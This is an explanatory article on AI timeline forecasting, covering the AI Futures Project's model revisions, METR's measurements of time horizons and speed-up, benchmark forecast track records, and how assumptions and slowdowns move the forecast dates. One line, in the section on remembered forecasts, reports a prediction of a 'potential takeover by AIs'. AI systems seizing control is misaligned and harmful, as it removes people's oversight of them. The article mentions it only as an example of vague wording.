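Lifland objected that the model is overconfident. Kwa drew each parameter independently, so high and low values tend to cancel out, and used the same path for future compute and staff in every simulation. If investors stopped paying for larger data centres in 2028, for example, progress would fall outside the model's range. Lifland's overall forecast in December 2025 had a 90th percentile of 2085, which leaves much more room for such surprises. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the project and puts little weight on the exact dates. He couldn't test the model on earlier years, because AI did very little research before 2025.

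The two approaches give fairly similar central dates, as Lifland's overall median for the Automated Coder is also in 2032. This mildly suggests that the AI Futures Model's date is not a result of its complexity, but the agreement is partly to be expected because Kwa took many of his assumptions from existing timelines models.

### Model results and overall views through 2026

Before publishing a forecast, the AI Futures Project adjusts its model's result for factors the model leaves out, and it has not always adjusted in the same direction.

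| Forecast | Milestone | Median from a model | Author's overall median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, Lifland | Superhuman coder | December 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025, Lifland | Automated Coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| December 2025, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | 2029 | 2030 |
| August 2026, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | May 2028 (simple uplift model) | November 2027 |
| November 2026, all authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | February 2027 (filtered model) | During 2027 |

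In December, Lifland chose a later date than the new model's to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. He had also thought the old model's date was too early in April 2025, and that instinct proved sound. The new model's date was already later than Kokotajlo's intuition suggested, but he still added a year out of caution.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount. Part of Kokotajlo's change came from his judgement that a one-year time horizon, shorter than he had previously required, would be enough to meet the threshold.

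### Replacing hours with uplift

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had come to share some of Kwa's doubts about the time horizon. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It adds two other ways to estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder would require, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

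They preferred uplift, and illustrated it with a simple formula:

time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

The formula subtracts one from the uplift because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's central guesses were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

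| Change to Kokotajlo's guesses | Date of Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | April 2030 |

Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 adds only about four months, so the threshold matters less than it did when the authors disagreed about the necessary horizon. The uncertainty is now about the present uplift. The value of 1.04 comes from the low end of a METR study, which METR thinks was biased downwards because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The value of 4 comes from Anthropic's April staff survey, which probably overestimated the uplift.

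The doubling time also involves judgement. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

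All three ways of locating the threshold gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. The three methods are not fully independent, though, because they use the same model to project effective compute. The authors' overall forecasts, which assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, still differed widely. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 90th percentile was October 2070, 40 years after Kokotajlo's.

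### The November revision

METR's assessment of Anthropic contradicted the model less than three months later. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred from the assessment that AI had raised the company's pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had in August put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

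In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. However, the new estimate of a 1.7 speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario.

Several simple extrapolations followed in response. A linear extrapolation of AI's recent gains in research taste gave a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027, and extrapolating self-reported labour uplift gave mid-2028. None of these calculations includes further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. But they rely heavily on information from one company, some of it self-reported.

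The filtered model's median of February 2027 includes that acceleration, but it uses only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. If 4% of 10,000 simulations matched, 400 would remain, all with unusual combinations of parameters. The forecast would then depend on the tails of distributions that the authors had chosen largely by judgement.

The matching simulations may also produce the right speed-up from the wrong cause. In the median matching simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's staff telling METR that AI played a mainly supporting role. If most of the real speed-up came from faster coding, the filtered model starts with too much research taste and its forecast date is too early.

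Lifland and colleagues examined the model's parameters and structure to explain its error, but reached no firm conclusion. They had published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain mistakes, but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

Overall, they thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had been about 2030, so he moved it roughly three years earlier. Kokotajlo had already given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029, so he changed his forecast less in response to the same evidence.

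METR's heavily redacted report was the largest reason for the revision. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of rapid self-improvement who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Naam also applies his criticism of benchmark horizons to the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The November forecast partly avoids this objection because it starts from a measured pace of progress instead of a time horizon, but METR measured that pace mainly with benchmarks.

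thezvi thinks the authors moved in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He also argues that much of the change was overdue, which would mean that the sharp move in November partly reflects how little weight the forecasters had given to the companies' own statements.

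## How past forecasts have turned out

Few forecasts of AI capability have resolved. Sarma and colleagues list this among the field's main weaknesses, because without resolved forecasts nobody can tell whose probabilities to trust. Benchmark forecasts are the easiest to score, since they usually give a specific date. Anyone can also check a forecast growth rate against each new model. But most forecasts of when AI will match human experts or automate research are still unresolved. Revising one of these forecasts doesn't show that the original date was wrong.

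### Benchmark scores

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss accurately, but it controlled the training run. Outsiders who forecast benchmark scores have been much less accurate, mostly because they underestimated progress.

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best benchmark scores for each of the next four years. He reported the first results in *AI Forecasting* (2022).

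| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 7% | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 44% | 57% | 67.5% |

Scores on MATH rose about seven times as much as the median forecast implied. The forecasters had expected a score of 52% in 2025, so progress was roughly three years ahead of their forecast. They were too optimistic only about how quickly researchers would make image classifiers resistant to deliberately altered pictures.

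A scaling law would have done worse than the forecasters on MATH. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the benchmark, extrapolated the trend in model size and estimated that a score of 40% would take about 10³⁵ parameters. Google's Minerva scored 50% with 540 billion parameters. Google had trained it on a large amount of mathematical writing and used its most common answer over many attempts at each problem. With a single attempt per problem, it scored about 34%. The extrapolation assumed that developers would keep using the same methods, but in mathematics they changed them within a year.

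The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament in 2022 for AI specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports the probabilities each group gave to what happened by mid-2025.

| Result by mid-2025 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
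| Best score on MATH | 21% | 9% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 44% | 20% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 9% | 2% |

Specialists in the field forecast more accurately here than others did, but they also underestimated the results. The four results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because better reasoning helps with most of these tests.

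Average scores across many tasks are easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, fitted curves to smaller models and used them to predict the scores of models with ten times the compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the overall score on a collection of difficult tasks and 18 points for individual tasks. Owen knew how much compute each model had used, but someone forecasting future models has to predict that too.

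Ho and colleagues write that an S-curve fitted to a new benchmark tends to overstate its difficulty while every model still scores close to zero, because all the data lie on the flat bottom of the curve. A forecaster who relies on that fit will predict the first good score later than it arrives.

Progress in 2025 again came mostly from new methods. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why the International AI Safety Report, an annual review backed by 30 countries, needed an update within the year. The best score had risen from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, and from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath. Developers achieved this largely without bigger training runs, so a forecast based on training compute alone would have missed most of it.

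### Growth rates

METR's main estimate in March 2025 was that time horizons doubled every seven months. It also noted that they might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six models supported this. The table projects forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading model, which had a horizon of about one hour, using doubling times of seven and four months.

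| Model | Forecast at 7 months per doubling | Forecast at 4 months per doubling | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 6 hours | 24 hours | about 40 hours (reported) |

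The seven-month trend would not have reached 40 hours until spring 2028, about 19 months after Astra's release. The four-month trend would have reached it about three months after the release. METR's wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the four-month forecast but excludes the seven-month one. METR's switch to new tasks explains a small part of the error in the last two rows.

METR's forecast for a horizon of one work-month, centred on mid-2029, has not yet resolved. If Astra's horizon really is 40 hours, models would reach one work-month in late 2027, before the forecast's 80% interval begins, even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months.

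The capability index has been easier to predict. Ho and colleagues estimate growth of about 13 points a year on Epoch AI's scale. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150, that rate implies 164 for September 2026, or roughly 162 to 167 across their interval for the growth rate. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, at the top of that range and about three months ahead of the central forecast.

Their formula for converting capability into hours has also been accurate so far. They fitted it when the longest measured horizons were a few hours, and it gives 42 hours for Astra, close to the reported work-week. Their longer-range forecast is a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks, which can't be checked yet.

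*METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January 2026 update, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. There was no sign of this by September 2026, and the horizon doubled about every three months between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The prediction still has a year to come true and its reasoning is sound, but the date was at least partly too early.

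Revenue has also grown faster than its earlier trend. In December 2025, the leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. The AI Futures Project extrapolated that trend to $100 trillion at the end of 2031. Todd put the growth rate in early 2026 at eightfold a year. The faster growth is weak evidence about revenue in 2031, because no industry has kept up such growth for long.

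### Dates for human-level AI

One of the oldest forecasts based on computing power clearly failed. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, each predicted the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a "surprisingly good track record", because these predictions look better today than what most people would probably have said at the time. But human-level AI has not been built yet, so this judgement relies on comparing old forecasts with new ones, and it could change if the new ones turn out to be wrong.

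Part of a forecast can be scored before its predicted date arrives, by checking its inputs. Cotra's 2022 move from a median of 2050 to 2040 was only a change of mind, but her estimate of algorithmic progress was far too low, an error that can be measured. Davidson's 2023 model had a similar problem, and updating its growth rates for compute and algorithms moved its date about a decade closer.

Forecasts in expert surveys have changed even faster. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Both changes are hard to interpret because rewording the same question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

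On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the expected wait for general AI has fallen from about 50 years to five. Surveys, markets and compute-based models have all moved in the same direction, which Sarma and colleagues treat as stronger evidence than a change in any one of them. That would be right if the methods were independent, but the people behind all of them saw the same new AI models and read many of the same forecasts.

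In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. This is one of the few forecasts that will soon come due. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes Anthropic as apparently the only AI developer with an official forecast, and is sceptical of it. In October 2026, AI was still mainly assisting Anthropic's own researchers, so the forecast looks likely to be too early. People may still disagree about the result, since a model could surpass prizewinners at proving theorems but be much worse at choosing what to study.

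### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* made unusually specific predictions. It predicted that agents in mid-2025 would be impressive but unreliable, and that the best would cost hundreds of dollars a month. This was a fair description of the products on sale. In the scenario, the fictional leading company also releases a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4, used about half as much.

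In the AI 2027 scenario, coding is automated in March 2027, 23 months after the scenario was published. A self-assessment put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a later estimate was about 75%. If the whole scenario slows down evenly, coding would be automated in March 2028 at 65% of the pace, or in November 2027 at 75%.

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues found that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. This doesn't mean the earlier grading was wrong. That grading measured how far AI had come, while the new figure measures how much AI now adds to the speed of research, so the first can be behind the scenario while the second is ahead of it.

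### How often the forecasters changed their minds

In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work was 2031. He moved it to 2033 in July and 2035 in November, mainly after corrections to his group's models. In November 2026, he and his colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that such AI would arrive before 2028. Over 19 months, the forecast had moved four years later and then about seven years earlier.

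Large revisions can be reasonable when the evidence is surprising, but they show that the earlier medians were fragile and that a forecast's stated confidence can be a poor guide to how soon it will change. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their timelines had barely moved and that better evidence had left them "somewhat more confident", but they replaced those timelines 12 weeks later.

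A forecaster's median can also move much further than the trend behind it. In the discussion of Kokotajlo and colleagues' April update, a reader calculated that the latest data put a one-month time horizon at 80% success only about six months earlier than another forecaster had estimated after GPT-5. But that forecaster had changed his median for full automation by two years. He replied that he now expected faster progress and more acceleration from AI. These reasons are legitimate, but they concern the part of the forecast that is hardest to check.

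### Who expected the acceleration

In August 2025, METR and FRI published a survey of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. Respondents estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed, with effective compute growing by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the specialists and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought faster growth in physical compute was unlikely and expected any acceleration to come mainly from improvements made after pretraining.

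The survey also asked how various discoveries would change the answers. If AI outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the medians would become 20.5% and 18%. The superforecasters would more than double their estimate, while the specialists would barely change theirs. Good results on day-long research tasks would change neither group's estimate much, since many participants already expected them by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the specialists would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters would still doubt it.

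METR's 2026 estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled could be consistent with the threefold increase in the question, because METR measured the doubling from a period when progress was already fast. Epoch AI's index rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. If Anthropic used to improve at about the industry's pace and is now 1.9 times as fast, it is gaining about 29 points a year, or 3.5 times the rate before April 2024. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, it is gaining 2.6 times as many points a year as the industry did before April 2024.

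The comparison is rough, partly because the earlier rate covers only about a year of the survey's six-year baseline. The event, to which the superforecasters gave an 8% chance, would require progress to average three times that baseline for two full years. It is still far from certain, but by late 2026 it looked considerably more likely than 8%.

Forecasts made much closer to the time also expected a smaller speed-up from AI. In August, for example, Kokotajlo gave less than a 4% chance to a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, and Greenblatt forecast a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up for 2026.

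The size of the error depends on how much one trusts METR and on when the speed-up occurred. If the true acceleration is 1.3, the low figure that METR said would not surprise it, and AI causes 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI is 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range. Lifland and colleagues also tested their model with an AI speed-up of only 1.2 in May, which would fall within that range, followed by 1.7 in November.

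Anthropic's published statements were closer to METR's result than these forecasts were. thezvi notes that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released six weeks before METR's report. Outsiders had good reason to discount a company's claims about its own progress, but they seem to have discounted Anthropic's too much. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes experts who had thought self-improving AI was further off and changed their minds after reading METR's report.

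### Which way the errors lean, and which method did best

Since 2021, forecasts have usually underestimated measurable progress. The errors are largest in mathematics and coding, where new training methods helped most. Several of the errors from 2024 onwards probably share one cause, the arrival of reasoning models, so counting them separately would exaggerate the bias. Shifting every forecast date earlier in response would assume that another change as large as reasoning models is coming.

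Forecasts of dramatic milestones have more often been too early than too late. Examples include Moravec's forecast for 2010 and the pace *AI 2027* predicted for its first year. People who publish precise dates for such events tend to expect them soon, so the direction of the error partly reflects who chooses to make forecasts.

There has been no fair comparison of detailed models and simple trends, because the models mostly predict events that have not happened yet. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that extending trends has worked better than intuition alone. The benchmark record supports this only in part, because the choice of trend mattered at least as much as the decision to use one. A recent trend predicted time horizons well, but the long-run trend was much too slow, and the scaling trend for MATH was wrong by many orders of magnitude.

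Kokotajlo's record gives some support to forecasting by intuition. He says he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 scenario that many readers consider accurate, almost entirely from intuition. In December 2025, he felt automated coding could not be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to his group's new model and moved his forecast later. By April, he had moved it earlier again. The milestone has not arrived, so it is too early to tell whether the model or his intuition was more accurate.

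### The forecasts people remember

Even a method with no predictive value will produce a few impressive forecasts. Suppose 100 people choose dates spread evenly over a century. About ten of them will be within five years of the right answer, whatever it is. If readers later look up only those ten, the group will seem to have had foresight. A fair test needs a list of forecasts compiled before the outcome was known, such as Steinhardt's contest or FRI's tournament.

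Readers can also forget the cautious parts of a famous forecast. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company, co-wrote the timelines forecast for *AI 2027* and predicted there that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. The others' medians were in 2027 and 2028, so this implies a date in the early to mid-2030s, which few people would have associated with a scenario called *AI 2027*.

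Vague wording can make a forecast impossible to prove wrong. thezvi reports that Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, now predicts very rapid progress with a "potential takeover by AIs within 6-12 months". A year without a takeover would not show that he was wrong, because by "potential" he may have meant possible but unlikely.

The AI Futures Project's November forecast is clearer, but it assumes that nobody substantially slows development. If companies do slow down, nobody will know whether the date would have been right. Forecasts of nearer, measurable quantities avoid much of this problem. Kokotajlo's 4% was embarrassing only because his model gave a definite probability for November and METR reported a figure to compare it with less than three months later.

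## Which assumptions move the date most

Kokotajlo's 4% came from one set of equations, with inputs drawn from ranges he chose. It did not account for the chance that the equations or ranges were wrong. Most published forecasts have this limitation, so a reader needs to know which errors a forecast's range covers as well as how wide it is.

### How errors reach the date

Random errors partly cancel out. If each of 13 capability scores is off by about 4 points in a random direction, their average is off by only 4/√13, or about 1.1 points. But if a faulty benchmark makes all 13 scores 2 points too high, the average stays 2 points too high however many models the forecaster adds. Statistical intervals usually cover only random error.

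They also leave out the analyst's choices. According to Bot Mutiny, other ways of doing METR's analysis lower the bottom of its range for Anthropic's speed-up from 1.5 to 1.1, which is almost no speed-up.

A calculation can also magnify an error. Whitfill and colleagues rearranged their slowdown model to estimate algorithmic progress:

growth of A = (growth of Y ÷ γ) − growth of C

If the time horizon Y doubles every seven months and training compute C grows fourfold a year, a γ of 0.45 implies that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year. A γ of 0.6 implies a 1.8-fold improvement, and a γ of 0.35 implies 7.4-fold. Whitfill and colleagues resampled METR's data 10,000 times, drawing a random γ each time. Their central estimate was also 3.5-fold, but the 95% interval ran from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

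When forecasters set a parameter by judgement, they have no data to resample, so they have to guess its range as well as its central value.

Finally, two forecasters may be dating different events. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* distinguishes between the time until a system with some ability exists, until it affects the physical world, and until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. If one forecast is for the first event and another is for the last, better data on AI progress won't make them agree.

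### What a simulation leaves out

Monte Carlo simulation accounts for uncertainty in many inputs at once. The forecaster gives each input a probability distribution, then draws one value from each and calculates the date, repeating the draw and calculation thousands of times. If a tenth of the runs reach the threshold before 2028, the estimated chance of reaching it by then is 10%.

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website that presents 10,000 runs of Davidson's model. The site also has a second set of runs that uses a more aggressive distribution for the compute needed to automate every task. Comparing the two sets shows how much the result depends on that assumption.

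Every run uses the same equations, so the spread of dates can't show what would happen under different ones. The ranges chosen for the parameters also limit the spread. In the eight-parameter model that Kwa published for METR, each distribution is a triangle that falls to zero at both ends, so no run can have slower automation than the slowest he allowed.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) implicitly assumes that data progress keeps pace with algorithmic progress, so none of its runs includes a separate data shortage. When Lifland adjusted for this and for unknown mistakes, the median date for the Automated Coder moved by about a year and a half, but the 90th percentile moved by 23 years, from 2062 to 2085.

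Allowing for the chance that a model is wrong moves the late end of the forecast most. As a rough example, suppose a model gives a 90% chance of reaching a threshold by 2035, and the forecaster thinks there is a one in five chance that the model is badly wrong. If the chance of reaching the threshold by 2035 is only 30% in that case, the overall chance is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%. The chance of a later date more than doubles, from 10% to 22%.

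### One change at a time

In the work-year example, the best models start with a 16-hour time horizon at 50% success and need seven doublings of four months each. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 months | |
| Threshold is a work-month (167 hours) | 14 months | −14 |
| Threshold requires 80% success | 37 months | +9 to 10 |
| True starting horizon is 8 hours | 32 months | +4 |
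| Doubling time is 89 days | 20 months | −8 |
| Doubling time is 7 months | 49 months | +21 |
| Each doubling is 10% shorter than the last | 21 months | −7 |
| Each doubling is 10% longer than the last | 38 months | +10 |
| Compute growth halves after a year, and horizon growth with it | 44 months | +16 |

Choosing a work-month instead of a work-year removes about 3.6 doublings. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds about 2.4, because that row assumes that models with a 16-hour horizon at 50% have a 3.1-hour horizon at 80%. Both choices move the date even if forecasters agree on how fast AI is improving. If the threshold is a work-year of a company's own research, the 18-fold gap estimated earlier for OpenAI would add another 17 months.

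In the table, changing the doubling time from four months to seven, both published estimates, moves the date most. But the ranking depends on how far the forecaster moves each assumption. That change in doubling time is large, while halving the starting horizon is small compared with METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6. A fairer test would vary each assumption over a range that the forecaster considers equally likely to contain the true value.

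Changing one assumption at a time also misses how the assumptions interact. Adding the separate effects of a seven-month doubling time and an 80% success rate to the original 28 months gives about 59 months. Changing both together gives 65 months, because the 2.4 extra doublings needed for an 80% success rate also take seven months each.

Kwa tested each parameter of his model by fixing it at different values and drawing the rest at random. He was unsure of the relative importance of labour and compute, but it had little effect on the date because both grow quickly, as automation multiplies labour and companies keep buying chips. Making ideas much harder to find (a β of 0.9) moved the median from 2032 to 2034. In the AI Futures Model, the parameter for superexponential growth can move the date by 21 years, so better evidence about it would be more useful than better evidence about most others.

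### Two errors together

Suppose the doubling time is four months, give or take one, and the number of doublings is seven, give or take two. The first uncertainty alone makes the wait 28 months, give or take seven. The second alone makes it 28, give or take eight. If the two errors are independent, they will often partly cancel, and the combined uncertainty is approximately

√(7² + 8²) = 10.6 months

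The range widens to about 17 to 39 months, which is narrower than adding the seven- and eight-month errors together would make it. The larger error contributes more to the total, so removing the seven-month error would cut the total only from 10.6 months to eight.

If the errors tend to point the same way, they cancel less. With a correlation of c between them, the formula becomes

√(7² + 8² + 2c × 7 × 8)

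At a correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty is 13 months. At 1, when the errors always move together, it is 15.

### Inputs that rise and fall together

Many inputs to AI progress are correlated because the same money pays for them. Todd describes a cycle in which better models bring in revenue that buys more compute. Faster research feeds the same cycle and, as Tadepalli argued, gives a company a reason to buy more chips for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues expect hiring to slow when compute growth slows, because investment drives both.

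A simulation that draws growth in research, revenue and compute independently will rarely produce a run in which all three are slow. If each has a 10% chance of slow growth, this happens in one run out of a thousand.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of an investment slump. Each of the three inputs has a 70% chance of being slow in a slump and about a 3% chance outside one. Each input is still slow 10% of the time overall, but all three are slow in about 3.4% of runs, compared with 0.1% if they were drawn independently. The same thing happens at the fast end. Independent draws therefore give too little probability to very early and very late dates, even if the distribution for each input is right.

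Drawing the contributions of compute and algorithms independently can make a forecast too uncertain. Suppose a capability index has risen by 14 points a year, and the forecaster thinks that compute and algorithms each contributed between five and nine points. If compute contributed nine, algorithms must have contributed five. Independent draws would produce totals anywhere from 10 to 18, even though the observed total is 14.

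One way to account for correlations between assumptions is to discard simulation runs that don't match the past, as Lifland and colleagues did with METR's estimate. This avoids having to specify the correlations directly, but it works poorly when few runs match.

### Pauses and policy

People can also decide to slow down. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August and stopped some of its other reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards. By early December, thezvi's *AI #197* was describing OpenAI's GPT 6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, though outsiders don't know how much of its training took place before the pause.

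A two-week halt to all progress would lengthen the 28-month wait by two weeks. Pausing only training may lengthen it by less, because researchers can keep finding better methods and the company can keep installing chips. When training resumes, the next model may be close to the old trend. In that case, the pause would delay a threshold only if models would otherwise have reached it during the pause or soon after.

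A lasting reduction in pace has a much larger effect. The Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* reports a proposal by Tao Lin, an Anthropic researcher, that AI companies cut the pace of their research to about a quarter. Lin expects AI that matches or beats the best experts in almost every field by about the end of 2027, 1.3 years after he spoke. If everything slowed to a quarter of its pace, that wait would become about five years, and the wait in the work-year example 112 months.

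But slower research doesn't necessarily slow the growth in compute. If algorithms provide 46% of the growth in time horizons, as in an estimate used earlier, and only their contribution slows to a quarter of its pace, the wait is 43 months. The effect of a slowdown therefore depends on which input it restricts.

Developers would also need a way to measure the pace. According to thezvi, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a possible measure. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 lowers it from 7.0 to 6.1. Base models have not yet gone through later stages of training such as reinforcement learning, so a limit on their perplexity alone would not restrict gains from those stages.

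Whether such a slowdown happens is mostly a political question. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call for a voluntary global slowdown, while Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and US President Donald Trump opposed it. Forecasters often avoid the question by assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown", as Lifland and colleagues did in November. Their date is therefore an estimate of what is technically possible if companies keep going.

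To turn a forecast that assumes no slowdown into an estimate of when the threshold will actually arrive, a reader has to factor in the chance of a slowdown. Suppose there is a 55% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and a 10% chance with one. If a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening, the overall chance is 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 10%, or 41.5%. Someone with these beliefs would think the threshold more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027 if there is no slowdown, but less likely than not overall.

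This may partly explain why Lifland and colleagues disagree with thezvi, who states the no-slowdown condition for his 2028 forecast but not for his lower estimate for 2027.

The chance of a slowdown probably depends on how fast AI is improving. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause because they now expect automated AI research soon. If rapid progress makes governments and companies more willing to act, scenarios with the earliest technical dates are also the most likely to include a slowdown. Removing the no-slowdown condition would then lower the probability of early dates more than that of late ones.

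Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing a forecast's conditions more deliberately, to estimate how the date would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. A government that hears there is a 20% chance of some event learns little about whether a particular policy would change that chance.

### Combining several models

When models disagree, a forecaster can average their probabilities. If one model gives an 80% chance of reaching a threshold by 2028 and another gives 20%, their equally weighted average is 50%. Averaging their median dates would hide the disagreement. For example, medians of 2027 and 2037 average to 2032, a year that may be unlikely under both models.

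Forecasters can also give more weight to models that have predicted well. The standard rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability it assigned to what happened. Suppose two models start with equal weight, and one assigned a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR later reported, while the other assigned 20%. The second model's weight rises to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.04), or 83%. Relying this heavily on one event is risky when METR would not be surprised by a much smaller speed-up.

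The AI Futures Project combines its evidence without a fixed formula. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues considered Anthropic's revenue growth, the expectations of researchers at AI companies, and how quickly events were unfolding compared with the *AI 2027* scenario.

The estimate of that pace depends on how one averages the graded predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% by averaging over categories of prediction, the method they preferred, and 75% to 84% by counting each prediction separately. If every part of the scenario slows by the same factor, automated coding arrives in July 2028 at a pace of 58% and in July 2027 at a pace of 84%.

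The November update included several simple models alongside the filtered one. One extrapolated how much research uplift AI gains with each point on the capability index. It gave December 2027 if self-reported uplift was accurate, and July 2027 if AI had provided no meaningful automation a year earlier. Another, a toy model by Davidson, gave superintelligence in about a year, but only if AI can keep speeding up its own software progress without more hardware.

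These results are close together partly because the models share inputs, such as METR's report. If five models had independent errors of equal size, averaging their forecasts would cut the error by 55%. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, averaging would cut it by only 8%.
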